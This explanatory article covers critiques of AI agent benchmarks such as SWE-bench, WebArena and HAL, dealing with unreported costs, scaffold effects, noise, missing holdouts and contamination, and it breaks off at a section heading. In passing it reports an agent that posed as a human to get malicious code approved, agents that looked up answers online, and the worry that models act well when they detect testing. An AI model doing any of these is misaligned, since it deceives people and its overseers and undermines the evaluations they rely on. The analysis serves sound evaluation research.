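# Critiques of AI agent benchmarks and of agent-centered accounts of AI risk

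## What are agent benchmarks, and what are the critics objecting to?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on an environment with little supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If a user asks about a crashing program, a chatbot will suggest a fix, while an agent will open the files, change the code, run the program and try again if it still crashes. An agent benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks, an environment for the agent to work in, and a grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent completed each task.

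Since 2023, AI companies, governments and charitable funders have put growing effort into these tests. Companies publish the scores when they release a model, and some also use them to judge whether the model is dangerous. Some critics say that the tests measure agents badly, while others say that agents are the wrong thing to measure, however good the tests get. People often confuse these two complaints, but an argument for one does not support the other.

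The line between an agent and a chatbot is blurry. The traditional definition in AI covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, including a thermostat. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, treat being an agent as a matter of degree. On their reading of the literature, a system is more agentic when its environment and goals are more complex, when it needs less supervision, and when the language model itself decides more of what happens next.

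### One task, from instruction to score

SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair, is among the most widely used agent benchmarks. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and maintain code. They kept the changes that fixed a reported problem and came with tests, then ran those tests and discarded any change for which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

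One of these, which *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) gives as an example of a good task, concerns SymPy, a code library for algebra. A user had reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because the code tried to use a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives that report as its instruction and a copy of SymPy's code from before the repair as its environment.

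A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold, the software around the model (prompts, tools, control loop), connects it to the code and turns it into an agent. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical scaffold. At each step the model writes a short thought and one command, and the scaffold runs the command, returns the output and prompts the model for the next step. Much of the design work went into small conveniences. The file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time, a search with more than 50 hits returns a request to be more specific, and a syntax checker rejects edits that would break the file.

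To fix a bug like SymPy's, an agent of this kind usually starts by writing and running a short script that triggers the crash. It then searches for the function's name, opens the right file, and repeatedly edits the code and reruns the script until the crash is gone, when it submits the fix. With the model GPT-4 Turbo, successful runs took a median of 12 steps and cost $1.21, while failed ones averaged 21 steps and $2.52. Yang and colleagues capped spending at $4 per task.

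SWE-bench uses a program to grade the agent. The program applies the agent's changes to the code and runs two sets of tests that the agent never saw. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed; for SymPy, the test checks that kernS now returns the right expression. Tests in the second set passed before the change and must still pass, which checks that the agent broke nothing else. If any test fails, the agent gets no credit for the task. Nobody checks whether the code is readable or how the agent arrived at it.

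The published score is the percentage of tasks solved. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 286 of the 2,294 tasks, or 12.47%. The best result in the original 2023 paper was 1.96%, from the model Claude 2 without an agent scaffold. A search program picked out some files, and the model wrote its fix in one go. By February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up selection of 500 tasks, was 80.9%.

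These scores measure a model and its scaffold together. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on a 300-task subset, depending on the scaffold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that the best outside scaffolds had their largest advantage over a minimal one in late 2024, with signs that the gap has narrowed since.

### Three uses of one number

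People use a score like this for at least three purposes. Researchers compare models to learn which changes in training make a difference, businesses choose a product, and safety teams try to judge whether a system is dangerous. OpenAI, for example, used SWE-bench as one of several tests for the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in its safety framework. A flaw that makes the score useless for one purpose can have little effect on its usefulness for another.

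Some benchmark tasks are impossible to solve without cheating. In one SWE-bench task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test requires a warning message with an exact wording, which the library's developers settled on in a discussion that the agent cannot see. Such tasks do little harm when comparing two models, since both fail them, but they are a bigger problem when judging danger because they make every model look weaker than it is. OpenAI cited this concern when it had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the SWE-bench tasks. The screening removed 68.3% of them, though it was deliberately strict, since an objection from any one of three reviewers was enough to remove a task.

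A benchmark compares models fairly only if none of them has seen the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had thought almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning drew on release notes that described the later change to the code. This is contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, and it lets a model pass an unfair task from memory. The company also audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because an earlier model often failed them, and found material flaws in 59.4%. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. If an agent that has not seen the answers fails all of these, it can score at most about 84%, which is close to the top score of 80.9%. A two-point gap between leading models in that range means very little.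 OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark but maintained that it had earlier given a strong signal of progress.

When a benchmark is used to judge danger, contamination tends to make a model look more dangerous than it is. That is better than underestimating the danger, but not by much if the safety team learns to discount its own alarms.

Buyers, scientists and people judging danger differ even more in what they need to know about cost. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents with about the same accuracy on a simpler coding test could differ in cost by almost two orders of magnitude, which a buyer needs to know. A scientist comparing models may reasonably ignore cost, since prices fall over time and large companies can charge less for reasons unrelated to the model. Someone judging danger needs to know what the system can do for a user willing to spend far more than $4 a task. In 2024 Yang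 and colleagues suspected that a bigger budget would add little, because 93% of their successful runs finished before the money ran out. That may have been right for GPT-4 Turbo, but it no longer seems safe to assume, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in mid-2026 that raising the limit on agents' computing power changes both how capable they look and how fast the field appears to move.

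### Why evaluators turned to agents

Language-model tests before 2023 mostly resembled exams. The model answered a question, often multiple choice, and the grader compared the answer with a key. El Filali and Bedar (2026) write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that such a test checks whether an output is correct, whereas a test of an agent has to check whether the system behaved correctly over time.

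The case for the harder kind of test was that an agent can do work that a chatbot leaves to the user, whether harmful or useful. Someone who gets a plan for a cyberattack from a chatbot still needs the skill and patience to carry it out, while an agent could carry it out itself. Cotra (2023), in *Two New Requests for Proposals*, a call for agent benchmarks from the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that agents could be more useful than chatbots and also more dangerous, "executing plans, rather than merely creating them." This was mostly a prediction, and Cotra acknowledged that agents were very new and had had little impact.

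Several institutions formed around that bet. METR is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as a team inside another nonprofit, announced its independence in September 2023, and by December was offering bounties for hard tasks to give agents. It is best known for a graph of the length of tasks that models can complete. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body founded in 2023, tests leading models before their release. Its *About* page gives its funding as £66 million a year.

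The test results gained a practical use through the companies' own safety frameworks, published policies that name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, introduced the first version of its policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, that version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies as of December 2025. The policies began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic (2026) still calls its own a voluntary framework, but GovAI notes that they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

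Agents have improved. In late 2023, the best models in the UK AI Security Institute's tests completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person an hour or more. By mid-2025 the figure was over 40%. On its website, METR used to list discovering new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI would probably do one day. It has since removed the item, explaining in a footnote that AI systems can now do it.

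This work led to what one can call the agent-centered risk framing, the view that the main danger from AI comes from systems acting autonomously, so research and policy should be organised around that danger. METR fits this framing almost entirely. The UK institute fits it only partly, since it also studies chemical and biological misuse, political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. The framing is more convincing today than it was in 2023. In August 2026, The Indian Express reported that an agent being tested at the UK institute had invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval for running malicious code on a live website.

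Even so, no benchmark can establish that autonomy should be the main worry. El Filali and Bedar distinguish risk assessment, which identifies the harms to worry about, from evaluation, which tests whether particular failures occur. Choosing to worry most about autonomy is part of risk assessment, and evaluators have usually made that choice before they write the first task.

### Who the critics are

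Measurement researchers accept that agents are worth testing but object to how people test them. Kapoor and colleagues say that benchmarks ignore cost, fail to separate the needs of scientists from those of buyers, and often lack a proper holdout set, which is a set of tasks kept from developers so that they can't tune their agents to the test. They add that published results are hard to reproduce, and they recommend more and better evaluation. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, introducing their 2026 paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, call for studies of agents at work among people and institutions as well as in the lab. Researchers from the UK institute worked on that paper with them, so the dispute does not divide neatly into insiders and outsiders.

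Sceptics of agent capabilities think the industry has oversold agents. In 2023, Cotra summarised their position as the view that language models' abilities have been overstated and that the technology will have a modest impact before it runs into fundamental limits. Some of the sceptics' evidence comes from evaluators. Chen and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR in which software work took longer with agent tools than without them.

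AI ethics researchers study what AI systems do to people now, through discrimination, surveillance, fraud and the treatment of workers. Their main objection, which even a flawless agent benchmark would not resolve, is that talk of autonomous agents directs money and political concern towards a hypothetical future and away from present harms and the companies responsible for them.

The critics whose outlook is closest to METR's are alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They share METR's fear of losing control of AI, but doubt that watching a model's behaviour will give enough warning. A model might behave well because it can tell it is being tested. Some would rather see the effort go into interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Others think nobody should build highly capable agents until someone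 knows how to control them.

These critics also disagree with each other. The sceptics think agents are too weak to matter, while the alignment researchers think they are too dangerous to build. At most one group can be right about a given system, though each might be right about systems a few years apart. Evidence that a benchmark understates what agents can do weakens the sceptics' case and makes the alignment researchers more worried. Ethics and alignment researchers may agree that the money spent on benchmarks should have gone elsewhere, but disagree completely about where. The ethics researchers' complaint applies even if agents work badly, because an agent that gets a third of its cases wrong can do a great deal of damage once a welfare office puts it in charge of benefit claims.

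## What does a score mean when cost and setup go unreported?

Critics object to unreported costs because an agent allowed several tries at a task will usually score higher than the same agent allowed only one. If a published score omits the number of tries or the money spent on them, readers cannot tell whether a higher score reflects a better agent or more tries.

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt and can reliably check its own answer, so it retries until it succeeds or has made k attempts. It fails only if every attempt fails, which has probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.6, allowing five attempts raises the chance of success from 60% to about 99%, though the underlying model is no better. The extra attempts add little cost because the agent usually succeeds on the first or second, averaging 1.65 attempts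 per task.

Real agents gain less from retrying than the formula implies. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, Kapoor and colleagues measured GPT-4 at 89.6% with one attempt. The formula gives more than 99.99% after five attempts, but they measured 92.0%. The attempts were far from independent because the researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies, to zero. The check was also imperfect, since the agent could run only the example tests that came with each problem, and a wrong program can pass those.

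Even with independent attempts and a perfect check, the formula overestimates success after retries when applied to an average, because some tasks are harder than others. If an agent has a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 30% chance on the rest, its average is 60%, but five attempts will solve about 92% of the tasks, not the 99% the formula predicts. If it always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the others, retrying gains nothing. Most cases lie in between. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one mid-range model five times on 32 test scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. With five tries and a perfect check, it would have scored 31 out of 32, though a user could rely on it for only 15.

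Evaluators can avoid the averaging mistake by calculating the chance of success for each task first, then averaging over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the chance that k runs picked at random include a success is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests agents on 75 machine-learning competitions, used this method and found that the share of medals rose steadily with the number of attempts. Success rates can keep rising over many more attempts. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose success rate rose from almost 0% to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

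### Cheap baselines against elaborate agents

By 2024, several elaborate agents had some of the highest reported scores on HumanEval. Reflexion has the model reflect on why its code failed before it tries again, LDB has it debug the program, and LATS has it explore alternative solutions in a branching search. Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with three simple baselines. "Retry" calls the model until the code passes the example tests, up to five times. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature to make later attempts differ more. "Escalation" starts with a small, cheap model and moves to more expensive ones only when the code fails. The table gives averages over five runs, at April 2024 prices.

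| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and scored five points lower. LDB scored about the same as warming at more than twice the cost. None of the papers that introduced these agents reported cost as a main result or compared its agent with baselines like warming.

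Unreported costs matter even to scientists who have no interest in prices. Researchers had come to believe that planning, reflection and debugging made agents more accurate, when simply repeating attempts could account for the gains.

HumanEval was an easy test, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that elaborate methods might help on harder ones such as SWE-bench. Some recent evidence suggests otherwise. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared a simple agent called Malena, which works in one continuous session, with more elaborate scaffolds. Malena matched or beat the elaborate scaffold in all 17 pairings of scaffold and model on MLE-bench tasks, and in all six on another benchmark. Replication by an outside group would be useful. A simple design can still be expensive, because a single session keeps growing and the agent resends its history at every step.

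### The Pareto frontier

A graph of accuracy against cost makes waste easy to see. The agents worth considering lie on the Pareto frontier, where no alternative does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. LATS is far from the frontier, and warming is both cheaper and more accurate.

Kapoor and colleagues also count mixtures of agents as alternatives, which makes the standard stricter. A single attempt by GPT-4 costs $1.93 and scores 89.6%. A developer who sent a random 76% of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation would pay the same and could expect about 91%.

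Developers can also design for accuracy and cost together. The HotPotQA benchmark contains questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles. A tool called DSPy can improve an agent's accuracy on it by adding worked examples to the prompt, but the user then pays for those examples on every call. Kapoor and colleagues changed the tool's search for prompts so that it looked for short ones as well as accurate ones. Running costs fell by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 questions.

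A benchmark that suits scientists comparing models can still mislead a buyer about cost. NovelQA tests whether models can answer questions about whole novels, and it gives the model all the questions about a book at once. Customers of a chatbot about novels would ask one question at a time, and the model would have to process the whole book each time. The main alternative is retrieval, where software finds the relevant passages and gives the model only those. Kapoor and colleagues found the two methods about equally accurate. Retrieval costs half as much under NovelQA's conditions but less than a twentieth as much when questions are asked one at a time, so a company that relied on the benchmark would misjudge the price ratio by a factor of ten.

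They propose publishing token counts alongside dollar costs. AI companies bill by the token, which is a chunk of text, so anyone with the counts can recalculate the cost when prices change.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The same group later tried to apply these recommendations at scale. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 agent runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total. A single program ran all the agents and recorded their token use and cost in dollars.

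Higher spending often brought little improvement in scores. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, reached the frontier on one benchmark, while the far cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash reached it on seven. A very cheap model can be on the frontier while solving few tasks, so Gemini's result does not necessarily mean it performed well. On the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 scored 42% for $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% for $1,577. Kapoor and colleagues present this as an effect of the scaffold, but the two agents also used different models, so the scaffold may explain only part of the gap.

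More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy either. The researchers compared runs in which the same model reasoned more or less before acting, and in 21 of 36 comparisons the extra reasoning left accuracy the same or lower. They describe this in their abstract as a reduction in most runs, which slightly overstates the result because the 21 include ties.

The dollar figures need some care because model prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* page on the leaderboard's website also says the costs leave out discounts for text the model has recently processed. Those discounts could be large because agents keep resending their history.

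Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks, checked a sample of the results by hand, and found problems that were not visible in the scores. Some agents had looked up the answers online. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, so the test setup may have caused some of the failures. In flight-booking tasks, agents sometimes paid with the wrong credit card. An agent that does this gets a zero, the same score as one that gives up, even though the mistaken charge would matter to the cardholder.

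The researchers also found from the logs that a scaffold they had used for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included actual test tasks in its worked examples. The scaffold came from the official repository. They discovered the problem only after paying for the runs, and had to throw the results out.

Princeton University's *HAL* website now lists 26,597 runs, but the team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability.

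### The same model in a different setup

The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, reports that switching scaffolds changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. These ranges are smaller than the one OpenAI reported for GPT-4, but larger than the usual gap between leading models.

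The leaderboard's own team reported a more striking case on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. With the team's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% and the newer Opus 4.5 scored 42%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 78% when Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, ran it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Corrections to the grading raised that to 95%. Opus 4.1 fell to 42% with Claude Code, according to Princeton University's *Claude Code* results page. Changing the scaffold therefore turned the older model's nine-point lead into a 36-point deficit, even before the grading corrections to Opus 4.5's score.

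The team was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. Either explanation would undermine the assumption that a standard scaffold tests every model fairly, and the team acknowledged that this assumption might no longer hold.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) found that neither commercial product gave a statistically significant improvement in time horizon over METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. Time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR suggests that the lack of improvement is partly because the products are mostly built for people who check in on the work, while its tests run without anyone watching. Together with the earlier result, this means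 that nobody can safely assume a scaffold's effect is large or small without measuring it for the model and tasks in question.

Other details of the setup can shift a score. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on TAU-bench between two ways of connecting to its model. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models because of infrastructure problems.

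### Missing error bars

The same agent can score differently from one run to the next, even in the same setup. When Kapoor and colleagues tried to reproduce published results in 2024, many reported scores were higher than the best of their five runs. Few papers gave error bars, perhaps because repeating a test is expensive. At $4 a task, one pass through SWE-bench could cost over $8,000.

They also found ordinary bugs. The developers of LATS and of a web agent called STeP had counted some wrong answers as right. In WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, the order of the tasks also affected results. The benchmark includes a copy of Reddit that limits how often a user can post, so an agent that gets all the posting tasks in a row is more likely to fail.

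Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the noise with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. The score for a single configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. If two equally good agents each have a standard deviation of 1.5, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so chance alone will often produce a two-point lead. Many papers report improvements of two or three points based on one run. Averaging five runs of each agent would reduce the gap's standard deviation to about 0.9.

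These figures apply to one benchmark, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises evaluators to measure the noise in their own tests before trusting a small gain. The noise can be much larger elsewhere. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested 432 configurations of an agent on each of four scientific tasks. Among genuine attempts, differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores.

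Running fewer tasks would free up money for repeats, but it could make comparisons between agents less reliable. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results to see how soon an evaluator could reliably tell which of two agents would come out ahead. This took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, and 90% on SWE-bench Verified.

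### What benchmark papers disclose

Some of this would matter less if researchers published their setups. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reported SWE-bench Verified scores that differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they still could not tell which to cite. They then audited eight papers introducing agent benchmarks and four introducing older tests without agents. They scored each paper on how fully it identified the benchmark and described the scaffold, model settings, cost and types of failure. The agent papers averaged 0.38 out of 1 and the older ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers received any credit for disclosing what it cost to run the model (inference cost).

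The audit's "none of eight" result is wrong, though the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) repeats it. MLE-bench was among the eight, and its paper reports that one pass through the 75 competitions with the model o1-preview used an average of 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. Token counts are enough for full marks on cost under the audit's own rules. The auditors had been unable to open a web version of the paper, so they scored it from the abstract and the code repository. They disclosed this, and also that one person had done all the scoring in a single pass.

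With that correction, seven of the eight still received no credit, which is poor. But all eight papers date from 2023 and 2024, and they introduced benchmarks rather than reporting results for new agents. Even then, there were exceptions outside the sample, such as *MLAgentBench* (2023), which reported that one full run of its benchmark with GPT-4 Turbo cost about $60.

Some recent work reports cost and setup more fully. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) gives average costs per task, which range from $4.90 to $54.90. The public leaderboard of Arena (2026) plots a Pareto frontier of improvement against cost per task. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard names the scaffold and its version for each entry, and lists the model Kimi K2.5 at $0.33 in one scaffold and $1.07 in another. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center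 for AI Safety checked its setup by reproducing a score OpenAI had published before it tested other models. Such reporting is still far from universal. In December 2025 the leaderboard team complained that most model results were published without naming the scaffold.

### Does a danger test need to count the cost?

Safety evaluators have a good reply to part of this criticism. A danger test should find the most that a system can do at any price an attacker could afford. An agent that needs a thousand attempts to produce one working cyberattack is still dangerous, because the attacker needs only one. On this view, retrying is a legitimate part of the test. Epoch AI similarly advises that a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but that finding the limit of their abilities requires the leading products.

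The reply works when the test finds a dangerous ability and the attacker could tell which attempts had succeeded, as someone breaking into a computer usually can. In other cases the attacker may be unable to tell, or may get only one attempt before somebody notices. A benchmark that counts the best of many runs picks out the best attempt for the agent, without error. Agents can be bad at judging their own work, and on *MLE-bench* the number of medals sometimes fell as an agent kept working, because it chose the wrong attempt as its best.

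Calling an attack "affordable" also leaves out how much it costs. Millions of people could pay for a $10 attack, while those who could pay for a $10 million one are mostly governments and large organisations. The two call for different safeguards, and an evaluator who reports only that the attack is possible doesn't help anyone choose the right ones.

The reply is weakest when an agent scores low, because a low score shows only that the agent failed with a particular scaffold and budget. An evaluator who wants to conclude more has to show that extra effort would not have changed the result. Someone who tested Opus 4.5 only with the CORE-Agent scaffold would have concluded that it could do 42% of tasks, when it could do nearly all of them. METR checked for this problem in its scaffold comparison by quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million. The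 preliminary result barely changed, which is decent evidence that the budget was not the limit.

The MLE-bench researchers, who wanted to know whether agents might speed up AI research, ran similar checks on GPT-4o. A second graphics processor made no clear difference, and in the logs they read, the agent never tried to use it. When they extended the time limit from 24 hours to 100, the agent slowly earned more medals, so its 24-hour score was not the highest it could reach.

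The reply also doesn't justify leaving the setup unreported when evaluators track progress over time. If each new model gets a bigger budget or a better scaffold than the last, scores can rise even if the models have not improved. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI addresses this with a one-sentence note beside the scores, stating that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026.

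## How can an agent overfit a benchmark?

An agent overfits a benchmark when part of its score depends on peculiarities of the test tasks and would disappear on similar new ones. Readers can't tell from the score whether the agent would do as well on tasks its developer had never seen, even when the developer fully reports the agent's cost and scaffold.

Plain language models can overfit a benchmark, mainly when test questions end up in their training data. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the problem is much more serious for agents. Agent benchmarks typically have only a few hundred tasks, so a developer can study each one and write what they learn directly into the scaffold. A model may not retain a test question that appeared once in its training data, but a scaffold with the answer in its code will produce it every time. In principle, a scaffold that looked up each task in a table of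 answers could score 100% on many agent benchmarks.

An agent overfits a benchmark more often through repeated tuning than through a lookup table of answers, which would be easy to spot. A developer runs the agent, reads its failures, and adjusts the prompt, time limits or error handling until it stops failing. Some of these changes would help on any task, but others help only on this benchmark. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call this benchmark-specific adaptation in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

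### What to hold out

The usual protection against overfitting is a holdout set. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out tasks should differ from those developers can see. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each had a suitable holdout.

| Level | What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
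|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One fixed kind of problem, such as US grade-school maths | More problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights after a website redesign | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Fully general | Tasks in different domains, such as web browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

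Suppose the holdout set for a flight-booking test contains new trips on the same website. An agent that has learned where the buttons are will pass, but it will fail if the airline moves them. That holdout would be good enough for the first level in the table but not for the second.

Only five of the 17 benchmarks passed, even though Kapoor and colleagues gave credit for a stated plan to add a holdout. Seven had neither a holdout nor a stated plan to add one. The count involves some guesswork, because many developers did not specify how general an agent their benchmark was meant to test.

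### STeP on WebArena

WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of six websites, including Reddit and an online shop. In mid-2024, STeP led its leaderboard with a score of 35.8%, more than double that of the best agent in WebArena's own paper and over ten points ahead of the runner-up.

STeP's developers wrote fixed procedures, which they called policies, for the specific tasks in the benchmark. For example, several of the Reddit tasks require opening a user's profile, which STeP does by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This always works on a frozen copy of Reddit, but a live site can change its addresses. Even if each policy has only a 2% chance of being out of date, a task that needs 20 different policies will succeed only about two-thirds of the time (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67).

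Kapoor and colleagues do not accuse the developers of cheating. STeP was a study of how to combine policies to complete tasks known in advance, and writing the policies by hand makes sense for that purpose. A company that fills in the same five web forms every day might want such an agent. But a buyer who expected a 35.8% success rate on unfamiliar websites would be badly misled, because none of the policies would apply there. Kapoor and colleagues expected the success rate to fall drastically on new sites, but did not test this.

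A high score doesn't always mean overfitting. Nadgir and colleagues tested whether near-perfect results on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific papers, carried over to 19 other tasks, mostly from fields the original lacked (physics, engineering and economics). Twelve agent configurations scored between 84% and 100%. Each task is worth about five percentage points, and the last round of corrections covered only tasks that agents had failed, which tends to raise scores. All twelve configurations also used Codex CLI, OpenAI's general coding product, so the result is little evidence about scaffolds built for CORE-Bench. Despite these limits, it is decent evidence that the models' abilities extend beyond the original test.

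### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became the standard measure of progress in AI coding. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only six points in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark.

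OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. Of the 138 problems, 59.4% had serious flaws: 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation, 18.8% had tests that checked for features missing from the description, and 5.1% had other faults. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

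The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* misread the figure as 59.4% of all the benchmark's tasks. The figure comes only from problems that gave o3 trouble, so it doesn't apply to the other 362. Few of those are likely to be impossible, since o3 solved them consistently.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that bad tests and contamination are separate problems with separate remedies, because a new task can have bad tests and a well-tested one can be in the training data. Both problems occurred together in SWE-bench Verified, where a model that had seen the original fix might remember the name get_annotation.

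To look for such memories, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task, the reference fix (the repair by the project's own programmers) and 15 turns to draw out details. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Given a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and the exact condition that the fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from code that a fix had deleted. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from little more than the task's ID.

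These examples show that all three companies' models had been trained on some of the answers. They don't show how much this raised the scores, because OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized. OpenAI urged other developers to join it in dropping the benchmark. The Decoder noted a possible strategic motive, since contamination can make rival models look better, though OpenAI's own model was also contaminated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still lists results on 484 of its tasks.

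### How much did memory help?

One way to test for memorization is to describe a bug to a model, without showing it any code, and ask which file needs fixing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% elsewhere. The gap could also arise because some projects have more predictable file names than others. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, therefore compared each benchmark task with another bug fix of similar size and date from the same project. Across 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 named a correct file in its top three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −3 to +23 points, so the true effect could be zero or large.

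In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same but made the code harder to recognize. They renamed files and functions (QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite), reordered definitions and rewrote some passages, while leaving the bug in place. Four models scored between 6.0 and 14.4 points lower on SWE-bench Verified, and renaming caused most of the drop in the three models for which they tested each change separately.

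Strange names might simply make code harder to work with. To check, the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. But the same model had lost about a quarter of its score on SWE-bench Verified, and a loss of that size here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

The disguise removes memorised answers, but it also removes the advantage of knowing a project such as Django, a popular web framework. That knowledge is useful to programmers who work on Django, so it would be too strong to blame the whole loss on contamination. For the models tested, familiarity of all kinds seems to have been worth several points, which is enough to reorder the top of a leaderboard but is only a minor part of the score.

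### What happened to the successor

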